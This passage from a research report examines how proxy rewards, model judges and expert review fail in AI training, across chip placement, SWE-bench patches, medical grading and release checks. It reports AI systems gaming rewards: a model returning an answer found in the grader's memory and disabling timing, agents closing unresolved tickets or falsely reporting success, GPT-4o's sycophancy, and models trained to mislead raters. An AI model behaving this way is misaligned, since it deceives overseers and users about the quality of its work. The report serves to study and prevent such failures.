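| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 |
| Google's method, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 |
| Commercial tool from Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 |

Simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, has the best proxy cost and the worst timing, while the reverse is true of the human expert's layout. A reward based on the proxy cost would therefore train a model to avoid the expert's layout. This case is extreme among the nine in the study, but human experts beat Google's method on the final measures in five of six cases on the two larger designs.

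Goldie and colleagues at Google replied in 2024 to an earlier version of the critique. According to Cheng and colleagues, they objected that the critics had skipped pre-training (practice on other chips before the real task), used too little computing power, perhaps stopped training too early, and tested technologies older than the 7-nanometre process Google had used. Some of these objections were fair. Cheng and colleagues then ran the method again with Google's released pre-trained model, twice the suggested number of training rounds, and 7-nanometre designs. They reached the same conclusions, although Google's method had better total timing than simulated annealing in six of nine cases. Both sides are heavily committed to their positions, and outsiders still cannot fully repeat the original experiment because Google has not released all its data and code.

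Some researchers learn the reward from expert examples instead of writing a formula. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, attribute the gap between reinforcement learning and human experts to the reward. They argue that experts care about qualities that simple formulas describe badly, such as the regular arrangement of macros. They collected 50 layouts, made with a human expert's help, for each of two designs, and treated each layout as a series of decisions about where to put the next macro. They trained one version of their reward model to score the expert's position above a random legal one. For the other version, EIM-D, they inferred a reward that would explain the expert's whole series of decisions.

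On contest designs the reward model had not seen, EIM-D cut wire length by 5.4% on average and the worst kinds of wiring congestion by more than 70%. The researchers chose reward models by how often they gave the expert's position a higher reward than several random alternatives. The version that learned from pairs scored almost perfectly on this test, but on one of the two training designs it led to worse wiring and timing than EIM-D, which had scored lower. Random positions are easy to beat, so the test was a poor proxy for the quality of the reward model.

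### Patches that pass the tests

Software seems to be the safest case, because programmers write the tests themselves and use them every day. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives the code and a problem description and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that should change from failing to passing, and others that should still pass. Model developers use similar tests as rewards.

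METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, checked how well passing the tests predicts the decisions of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models from Anthropic and OpenAI without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted.

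The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Reviewers evidently differ, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of problems, the model scores 50%. On this scale the models still scored an average of 24 points higher on the tests than with the maintainers, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points. The 68% comes from only 47 patches and could plausibly be between about 55% and 80%, which would change the adjusted gap but not remove it.

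Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem, even though they had passed every test. Higher test scores did not always mean better patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches had faults in their core function. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

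METR had run a smaller review in 2025, with 18 tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers. The new study uses maintainers, who are better judges, but it gave the models one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model tested dates from 2025. The study also does not show how much of the gap comes from training on tests, which would require comparing models trained with and without them.

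The tests can also reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark as flawed, after OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found this fault in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of problems were flawed. A developer can repair such tests by checking them once, but catching a bad patch that passes requires something like a maintainer's review of each attempt.

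### Why familiarity with the field did not help

These measures had worked well enough in ordinary use because people's judgement had already removed the absurd or careless candidates, and the measures only had to rank the rest. A chemist applies logP to compounds she already considers sensible, which would not include candle wax. An engineer compares the wirelength of layouts that other engineers have drawn with timing in mind. Maintainers write tests to catch slips by colleagues who share their conventions. An optimiser searches without that filter, so it finds high-scoring candidates that nobody in the field has had reason to consider.

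Health costs went unchallenged for a different reason. The program did not search for anything, and its predictions were accurate, so analysts who compared predicted with actual costs found no fault. The disparity appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the diagnoses and blood tests of patients with the same score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care would distort a cost-based measure, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment.

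This weakens the argument that practitioners should choose the target because they know what good work is. They also need to ask what could score highly and still be bad, as training specialists habitually do. Those specialists would struggle to answer that question alone in most of these fields. One simple safeguard is to optimise against the proposed number for a short time and show the highest-scoring results to someone who does the work. A chemist would reject a 60-carbon chain at a glance. A maintainer would need longer to judge a patch. A chip engineer could not judge timing by eye, so the highest-scoring layouts would have to go through the full design process.

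## Can model judges or assisted non-experts replace expert graders?

An expert can review a dozen high-scoring results, but training needs a score for every attempt, and a single run can produce hundreds of thousands. Developers therefore look for a cheaper grader that reaches the same verdicts, either a model judge or a non-expert assisted by a model. Experts sometimes disagree with one another, so no substitute can agree with all of them all the time, and the fair test is whether it agrees with an expert as often as a second expert does.

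### How often experts agree

Lyu and colleagues report that the three physicians who compared each pair of answers for ClinAlign were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest. In a two-to-one split, one of the three possible pairs of physicians agrees, so two physicians agreed on about 70% of the questions on average (0.552 + 0.448/3).

Two people who toss coins agree half the time, so researchers usually report kappa, a measure that removes agreement by chance:

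kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The physicians agreed with each other 70% of the time and with chatbot users 60–64% of the time, a difference of only 6 to 10 points. Lyu and colleagues instead contrast the 60–64% with the physicians' kappa, which was 0.47 for all three and between 0.42 and 0.51 for each pair. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 at complete agreement, so it shouldn't be compared with a raw match rate. (With a choice between two answers, 70% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.40, so the physicians may also have had the option of a tie.)

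Physicians also disagreed over whether answers met HealthBench's criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined the sources of this disagreement. Differences between individual physicians explained very little of it, and no specialty stood out. Nearly 82% of the variation was specific to the particular case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked information that a further question could have supplied, but no higher when further questions could not have resolved the uncertainty. Disagreement also peaked for answers of middling quality, partly because people rarely disagree about answers that are plainly good or bad. Missing information and middling quality each explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement has no known cause. A company could still try to reduce disagreement by giving its experts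 fuller cases to grade.

Agreement between experts also depends on what they are judging. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two clinically trained annotators rate 60 replies by GPT-5.6 to people who had written about their troubles on Reddit. The annotators agreed well on how far a reply soothed the writer (kappa 0.80) and on how far it offered another way of seeing the situation (0.69). They agreed much less on how far it endorsed the writer's own view of events or of other people (0.40, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.64). Matching an expert is therefore a higher standard for some qualities than for others, even within the same reply.

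### Model judges beside the experts

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) compares model judges with expert graders in law and finance. The Scale AI benchmark has 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three language models grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks against the criteria. The table gives each grader's average agreement with the experts.

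| Grader | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

The experts scored slightly higher than the models on one measure and slightly lower on the other, so GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were about as good as a second expert. The team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. If about half of the criteria hold for a typical answer, a kappa of 0.589 means that two experts agree on about 79% of them. The median legal rubric has 17 criteria, so two lawyers would disagree on three or four. Experts often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion even though the rules required each criterion to test a single point on which most readers would agree, and an independent expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid.

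This result supports replacing the experts who apply grading criteria, but not those who write them, because the judges used criteria that lawyers and financiers had already written.

Model judges have also done well at choosing between whole documents. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, asked 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI to compare machine-written research reports. Each person judged one of ten pairs, giving five verdicts per pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The model matched the experts' majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs.

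If experts make random mistakes, a judge can agree with them more often than they agree with one another. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert picks it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)², or 0.58 when p is 0.7. A judge that was always right would agree with an expert only 70% of the time. Agreement of 68% is close to that maximum and implies a judge that is right about 95% of the time.

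That estimate is too generous to rely on. With ten pairs, the margin of error around 68% runs from 54% to 80%, and at 54% the judge would be right only 60% of the time, worse than a single expert. The calculation also assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent. If they all favour confident, well-formatted reports, a judge with the same bias would score just as highly.

### Why an average of experts flatters the judge

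Many studies compare the judge with the average of several experts, which makes the judge look better. Chi and colleagues had Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 rate replies to Reddit users. On endorsement, the models' kappas with the experts' average were 0.63 and 0.65, while the two experts' kappa with each other was 0.40. Chi and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that the models outperformed the experts, because averaging cancels some of each expert's errors, so the models were compared with steadier ratings than the experts were.

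The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. If r_JE is a judge's correlation with one expert and r_EE is the correlation between two experts, then the judge's correlation with the average of k experts is

r = r_JE × √( k / (1 + (k − 1) · r_EE) )

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that confirm this. Its judges had a correlation of 0.418 with a single human rater, while the raters had a correlation of 0.474 with each other. Against the average of three raters, the judges' correlation was 0.519, as the formula predicts. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would wrongly suggest that the judges agreed with a human rater more closely than another human did.

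If the kappa for Chi and colleagues' judges behaves like a correlation, inverting the formula gives a rough estimate of how those judges would have compared with a single expert.

| What the raters judged | Two experts with each other | Judges with the experts' average | Judges with one expert (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.67 and 0.72 | 0.64 and 0.68 |
| Another way of seeing things | 0.69 | 0.71 and 0.65 | 0.65 and 0.60 |
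| Endorsement | 0.40 | 0.63 and 0.65 | 0.53 and 0.54 |

On this estimate, the model judges do worse than a fellow expert on the quality that experts find easiest to judge, and better on the one they find hardest. The second result may only mean that the models were more consistent than two annotators who had trouble with the category.

### When judges agree mainly with one another

A company without experts has good reason not to trust a model judge just because other models agree with it. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) used replies arguing against hateful messages, which five specialists had scored for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and whether somebody could post them without editing. When twelve language models compared replies to the same message, the one that came closest to the experts, OLMo 2 32B,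 had an average kappa of 0.390 with the other models but only 0.107 with the experts. On whether a reply was fit to post, its kappa was close to zero with the experts and 0.746 with one of the other models.

These numbers may make the models look worse than they are. All twelve were open models, mostly from 2024, and several gave nearly every reply the same score when rating replies one at a time. The researchers also inferred the experts' preferences from separate scores instead of asking for them directly, and about half of the comparisons were ties. The experts may also have disagreed a good deal among themselves. But none of this explains why the models agreed with one another so much more.

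Mukherjee and colleagues compared agreement among model judges, among people, and between the two. In their main dataset, three people rated each answer to questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer was linguistically acceptable, five judges agreed with one another about as much as people did (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but their correlation with people was only 0.207. On whether an answer completed the task, which a reader can check against the instructions, the judges' correlation with people was 0.418, or 88% of the human level.

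Adding judges helps only up to a point. The researchers set one person aside and compared that person and the judges with the average of the other two. They report the results as angles, which the table shows as approximate correlations.

| What the raters judged | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Limit for a panel of any size | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
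| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Invented content | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

On the checkable quality, two judges together did better than one person. On the other two, no number of judges would quite match one person, although the gap for invented content is tiny. The researchers extrapolated these limits from five judges, some of them old, and judges may be weaker in Indian languages than in English. The pattern still matters for evidence earlier in this report, because Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models to decide when a training judge was wrong. That panel was probably reliable when it checked single criteria, and less so when it rated whole answers.

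Training judges on human ratings improved their agreement with human raters only slightly. On a second dataset, of health advice in three Indian languages, three open models began with an average correlation of 0.08 with human raters. Training widened the range of their scores from about a third of the human range to match it, but raised the correlation only to 0.13. One of these models reached 0.18 when given human-rated examples to consult while grading, which was better than GPT-5.5's 0.12 but still low.

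### Answers that training has shaped to please the judge

A judge that matches experts on ordinary answers may still fail as a source of reward. For example, a judge of legal answers might be perfect except that it credits any properly formatted case citation, including an invented one. If 2% of ordinary answers contain an invented citation, the judge agrees with a careful lawyer on 98% of answers, far more than any grader in PRBench. In training, however, the judge scores an answer with an invented citation above an otherwise identical answer with no citation. If each round of training raises the odds of an invented citation by half, ten rounds raise the share of answers containing one from 2% to 54%, and the same judge is then wrong about most answers.

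Agreement studies test a judge on the answers that models happen to give, but training pushes a model towards answers that the judge overrates. Presumably nobody had trained GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on o4-mini's scores for PRBench's tasks, so a kappa of 0.603 is weak evidence of how o4-mini would perform as a training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge looked only slightly worse than the strong one on ordinary answers, but it was heavily exploited in training.

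Researchers can look for such weak points by planting errors. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by a single flaw in the experimental design. The models missed many of the flaws, and their verdicts shifted with the order of the proposals. They also rewarded specific detail, openly described procedures and conventional practice, even when those features contained the flaw. A model in training can easily learn to supply all of these. The researchers regard their accuracy figures as optimistic, because a real proposal can have several weaknesses and comes without a sound version for comparison.

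Artiles and colleagues worked in the same field and found that a frontier model's judgments were in line with expert opinion. The two results are compatible, because it is easier to agree with people who each read one pair of reports than to find a deliberately planted flaw. People might have missed many of those flaws too. A developer who wants to know whether a judge catches serious errors therefore learns more from planted errors than from a kappa, but needs someone who knows the field to plant them.

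### Non-experts on their own

People without training in a field cost far less than experts and can recognise some kinds of quality. Chi and colleagues had 94 untrained American adults grade emotional support, with about three raters for each reply. By majority vote, the raters found 86% of the soothing that both clinical annotators had confirmed, but only 60% of the endorsement (18 of 30 instances). They also reported endorsement in 14% of the cases where both annotators saw none.

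GPT-5.6 answered each post once as a friend and once as a therapist. As a friend, it endorsed the writer's view of events more often, by 13 percentage points, but the raters found both roles about equally helpful overall, giving the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Endorsement is sometimes right, for instance when somebody really has treated the writer badly, but a reward based on these ratings would not discourage it when the writer may be mistaken.

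Lay approval can do more damage when it is used as a training signal. In 2024 Wen and colleagues trained language models on the approval of people who had only a few minutes to check each answer. The models became better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks, and the people accepted more wrong answers than before. As with the invented citation, the problem was a weakness in the grader. These raters had little time, and training favoured the answers whose errors took longest to find.

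### Sandwiching and debate

If unaided non-experts fall short, a model might make up the difference. Cotra, a researcher in AI safety, proposed a way to test this in 2021, which became known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The experiment has three steps:

1. Non-experts, who know what they want but cannot reliably check the result, supervise the model with the help of some technique.
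2. Experts, who have taken no part so far, evaluate what came out.
3. The researchers measure the gap between this result and what expert supervision achieves.

The experts make it possible to check whether the technique works, so that people can later use it where no expert is available. In an early version by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could question an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it.

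*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who want software but lack the skill to specify it fully or check the code. Expert review of a large program is expensive, and programming mistakes would obscure whether the model had understood the request. The researchers therefore have the model write a requirements document, which the expert evaluator assesses instead of the code. Reward design has a similar problem, and a written document could help there too, because a physician who can't read training code can still read a statement of what the model will earn points for.

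Debate is the best-known technique for helping a non-expert judge. Two models defend opposing answers, and the judge picks a winner. The hope is that a layperson who would miss an error alone can recognise it once the opposing model points it out. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped non-experts, both people and weaker models, reach the right answer more often than "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer.

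*Confirmation bias* (2025) questioned whether that was a hard test. The consultants in such experiments argued for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who trusted them did no better than chance. In practice, people consult a model that is meant to give the right answer and usually does. The researchers used this setup, called open consultancy, as the baseline in two studies with human judges, and none of the assistance they tried beat it overall. As of July 2025, they knew of no published experiment in which any such technique had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

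A little arithmetic explains why it is hard to improve on a good model. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the person overrules it on a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. If overruling a wrong answer always corrects it, the pair's accuracy is

0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × c

The person improves on the model's 90% accuracy only if the share of its errors they catch is more than nine times the share of its correct answers they reject. Someone who catches half of the errors must therefore reject fewer than one in 18 correct answers. Chi and colleagues' lay raters caught 60% of the cases of endorsement and raised a false alarm in 14% of the other cases. At those rates, the pair here would be right 83% of the time, and the person would do better to accept everything the model proposes.

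Debate may still be useful during training to stop a model from gaming its judge, as the title of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) indicates. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward, so the result does not settle whether debate would stop a model from gaming human raters.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some tasks are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may be unable to name the right diagnosis for a patient with several illnesses, but can confidently rule out heart failure. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using these judgments, called complementary labels, to evaluate and train models.

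The measurement is possible because a wrong answer has a known chance of hitting the option that the expert excluded. Suppose each question has K options and the expert excludes one of the wrong ones at random. A model with accuracy A then picks the excluded option with probability h = (1 − A)/(K − 1), so

A = 1 − (K − 1) × h

If a model picks the excluded option on 5% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 85%. At this level of accuracy, the company needs more than three times as many questions as it would with full answers to get an equally reliable estimate. The estimate will also be too high if experts mostly exclude absurd options, because the model avoids those anyway.

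This approach still uses experts but asks them an easier question. It suits multiple-choice tasks best, because an open-ended treatment plan has no fixed list of options to exclude.

### A noisy standard, or several legitimate ones

How a company should handle expert disagreement depends on its cause. In ClinAlign, three physicians agreed unanimously in 55.2% of cases, which fits two very different explanations. One is that every question has a better answer, and each physician picks it about 82% of the time. Three physicians would then be unanimous in 0.82³ + 0.18³ of cases, or about 55%. A majority of three would be right 91% of the time, and a majority of five 95%.

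Or perhaps 40% of the questions have an obvious answer, and the profession is evenly divided on the other 60%, for example because some doctors prefer a thorough reply and others a short one. Three physicians would all agree by chance on a quarter of the divided questions, which again gives 55% agreement (0.40 + 0.60/4). In that case neither side is making a mistake, and adding more physicians would only show the division more clearly.

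Having nine physicians judge the same questions would help show whether the disagreement comes from error or from a real division of opinion. Error should produce a five-to-four split on only about 6% of questions, compared with about 29% for a real division. At roughly a minute per judgement, as ClinAlign's hours imply, 300 questions would take 45 hours of physician time and cost about $1,080 at that study's rate.

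The existing evidence slightly favours error as the explanation for disagreement between experts. PRBench's professionals accepted nearly all the criteria but disagreed about whether an answer met them, which looks more like misreading than a difference of principle. Individual physicians differed little in HealthBench, so the profession does not seem to be split into fixed camps, though physicians could still divide differently from case to case.

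A training set should give a split verdict less weight than a unanimous one, whether graders disagree because some are mistaken or because opinion is divided. In the first case, a unanimous choice by three graders is right about 99% of the time and a two-to-one choice 82%. In the second, a two-to-one vote could as easily have gone the other way.

Because experts make mistakes, those who want practitioners in charge can't rely on one senior expert's verdict. Taking the majority of three opinions is affordable, because the third is needed only when the first two differ. With ClinAlign's physicians, this would take an average of 2.3 opinions per question instead of three. Disagreement over standards is a harder problem for this view, because somebody has to decide whose standard counts. Lovejoy recommends giving one principal expert the final say, but that is a management decision that medical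 knowledge alone can't justify.

If experts disagree because they make errors, the case for training specialists is stronger, since a consistent model judge can outperform any one expert, as GPT-5.5 may have done on the research reports. If they disagree because the profession is divided, a consistent judge applies one standard that no practitioner chose. Mukherjee and colleagues found that model judges differed most from human raters on the qualities where the raters' scores varied in more independent ways, but the comparison covered only nine combinations of subject and quality.

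When a small sample of expert marks is scaled up, about 18 of every 100 marks in the sample may be wrong if they come from a single expert as inconsistent as ClinAlign's physicians. Specialists can catch many of these errors by having a second expert mark the same cases. Where experts apply different standards, the sample must include experts who disagree, and the rubric must say which standard applies when. Sometimes the question itself can specify the standard. PRBench's lawyers were free to disagree about the law in general, so Akyürek and colleagues encouraged them to indicate the jurisdiction in their questions, partly to make the rubrics less subjective.

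## What expert evaluation adds during training

Experts help build the reward when they write criteria or label documents. They can also examine the results of training without changing the reward. Training is designed to raise the reward, so developers cannot tell from a rising score whether the work has improved. The table lists the four points at which developers bring in experts. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

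| Use | What goes in | What comes out | What it can reveal that the reward cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the grader before training | Answers that the grader has also scored | An agreement rate and a list of disputed verdicts | Errors in the grader itself |
| Reading attempts during training | Full records of a few attempts | A description of how the model works and where it fails | Shortcuts that earn high scores, and low scores caused by faulty software |
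| Blind comparison of checkpoints | Unlabelled answers from two versions of the model | A win rate, with reasons | Whether the newer version is better overall, including in ways no criterion names |
| Review before release | The finished model, in realistic use | Objections and advice on whether to release it | Problems that nobody thought to measure |

### Checking the grader

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, shows how a developer can check a grader. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work by models and by a human professional. The researchers also trained an automatic grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. They measured how well it matched the experts as

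agreement = average of (1 − |H − A|)

Here H is the expert's verdict and A is the grader's. Each is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better, and 0.5 for a tie, so a grader gets half credit for choosing a tie when the expert picks a winner. The grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

The gap is wider than the five-point figure suggests, because some of the agreement is due to chance. The grader also performed worse when judging work by strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models favour their own answers. Developers risk the same bias when they grade a model with a closely related one.

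Agreement between the grader and the experts was highest for weak models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's. GPT-4o beat the professional in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human's work would probably have agreed with the experts on most of them. A check before training uses the model's weakest answers, so it is an easy test. Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges also looked similar on ordinary answers, but training with them produced very different models. A developer therefore needs to repeat the check on answers from partway through training.

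*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to grade GDPval tasks and found that the model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. A developer could learn more from reading the nine disagreements than from the percentage, because they would show whether the model keeps making the same mistake.

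### Reading attempts

A grader usually scores only the result of an attempt. The full record, called a trajectory, also contains the model's reasoning, the tools it used and the errors it met. Auriel gives an example from a public collection, in which a coding agent tried to fix an error in a software library. After 185 messages it reported success, but its code passed only the tests it had written and failed the project's tests. If the agent's own tests had supplied the reward, training would have reinforced a repair that did not work.

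She also cites a case that METR found in 2025, in which a model got a score that would have looked excellent on its own. The model had found the correct answer in the grader's memory, returned it, and disabled part of the timing mechanism so that its code appeared fast.

Faults in the training software can be just as hard to see. Auriel's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, from June 2026, describes cases where the grader works as designed but the agent learns the wrong behaviour. In one, a sales agent trains on a simulated customer database that returns information several minutes old when it is busy. The agent makes sensible decisions based on the old information, loses points for them, and learns to send marketing emails instead of updating the customer's record. In another, a support agent earns points whenever a ticket's status changes to "resolved", so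 it learns to close tickets while the customer still has the problem.

Auriel's rule is that if more than 5% of attempts fail because of the software, the developer should repair the software before training any further. She needs about 90 minutes to read ten attempts, but at a failure rate of 5% there is a 60% chance that none of the ten failed this way. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, she would have to read 59 attempts, which would take almost nine hours. Reading is better for finding faults that recur. She suggests comparing at least five attempts at the type of task the model keeps failing, to see whether it goes wrong at the same decision each time.

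A training specialist who does not practise in the field can still see that an agent repeats the same search 30 times, or that one attempt has left files behind for the next. But one of Auriel's questions is whether the person reading the record could solve the task with the information the model had, and for a legal task only a lawyer can answer it. She mentions a contract-review model that marks a British clause as non-standard because it learned American norms. An engineer reading that record would find a tidy argument and would not notice the mistake.

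These recommendations are based on her experience, and she gives no figures on how often reading has saved a training run. Experts will use their time better if someone first picks out suspicious attempts, as *Trajectory Inspection* did for sepsis.

### Comparing versions blind

In a blind comparison, the developer gives two versions of the model the same tasks, removes the labels from their answers and shuffles the order. Experts pick the better answer and say why. GDPval used the same method, mostly to compare models with human professionals. Even without labels, the source of an answer was sometimes recognisable, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself.

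Experts' reasons for their verdicts can be as useful as the verdicts themselves. These reasons showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, so the researchers wrote a prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The prompt eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDF files and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

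A win rate does not measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. These experts judged its work unfit for use in about 29% of their ratings, including roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, a category that covers things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was the better of the two. A new checkpoint could win more often and still make more catastrophic mistakes, so experts should rate severity as well as choose a winner.

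OpenAI collected expert ratings when it changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners supported the work, some by writing ideal responses and others by analysing or rating the models' responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared the October version of GPT-5 with earlier models. OpenAI also scored the October version automatically on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type.

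| Type of conversation | Responses the clinicians reviewed | Drop in undesired responses, compared with GPT-4o | Automatic score, August version of GPT-5 | Automatic score, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automatic scores suggest a larger improvement. They rose from 27% to 92%, so unsatisfactory responses fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, whereas the clinicians saw a drop of 39%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the clinicians' baseline was GPT-4o and the automatic test's was the August version of GPT-5. The automatic test was also more closely connected to the training, because OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, used them to teach the model, and then scored it against the same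 guides.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of responses. OpenAI does not say whether it hid the models' names from them, or whether any clinicians who rated responses had also written ideal ones. It reports relative drops without the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell how many dangerous answers remained after a 52% drop.

### Review before release: the GPT-4o update

A well-known failure of a release review happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April, changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and started restoring the old version the next day.

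OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update was released. Candidate models go through automatic tests, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and a trial with a small number of users. The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model, but none of the automatic tests for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some of the staff who tried the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it released the model. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automatic tests and the user trial outweigh the judgement of the staff who had tried the model.

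The case supports hands-on review, but less strongly than its fame suggests. The testers had discussed sycophancy before but did not identify it in this version, though some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI also does not report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If such doubts were common, they would have been weak evidence of a problem with this update.

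OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who know its rules for good behaviour thoroughly. They were not domain experts such as physicians or lawyers. A therapist might have recognised at once that the model was validating harmful beliefs, but there is no report that one was consulted.

OpenAI has since promised to block a release over qualitative concerns even when the user trial looks good, to test for sycophancy, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. The first promise matters most here because the testers had warned OpenAI before the release.

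Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians in 2026, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. If each conversation produced one rating, about 28 responses failed, and a developer can learn from those. Even a review of this size would probably miss very rare faults. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 has only a 7% chance of appearing in it.

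### How a check loses its value

Expert verdicts are expensive, so developers are tempted to use them twice, first to evaluate a model and then to train it. Verdicts become less useful for evaluation once they feed the reward. Suppose a panel of physicians reviews 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain a serious error. The panel notices 90 of the errors and misses 10 of a kind that physicians tend to overlook. The developer turns the panel's objections into a reward, and training removes 80 of the 90 errors it noticed. Training does nothing about the 10 errors the panel missed, because the reward does not depend on them.

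The same panel now reviews another 1,000 answers, finds 10 errors and misses 10. The model is better, but the panel catches only half of its errors, down from 90%. The physicians are no less competent than before, yet they report an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%. If the errors they miss also make an answer more convincing, training will add more of them, and the true rate can rise while the reported rate keeps falling.

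Something similar happened with GPT-4o. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The trial before release then measured the same kind of ratings, among other things, and a model that had learned to please users was bound to do well on them.

Bringing in new reviewers is not enough if they share the weaknesses of the old ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), discussed in the previous section, used raters who had not supplied the rewards. After the model was trained, their error rate still rose from 40.8% to 48.2% and from 42.9% to 58.5% in two reading experiments, and from 31.3% to 45.7% in programming. The programmers typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, and the model had been rewarded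 for passing two simple tests, so training made its programs better at passing the kind of test the reviewers used.

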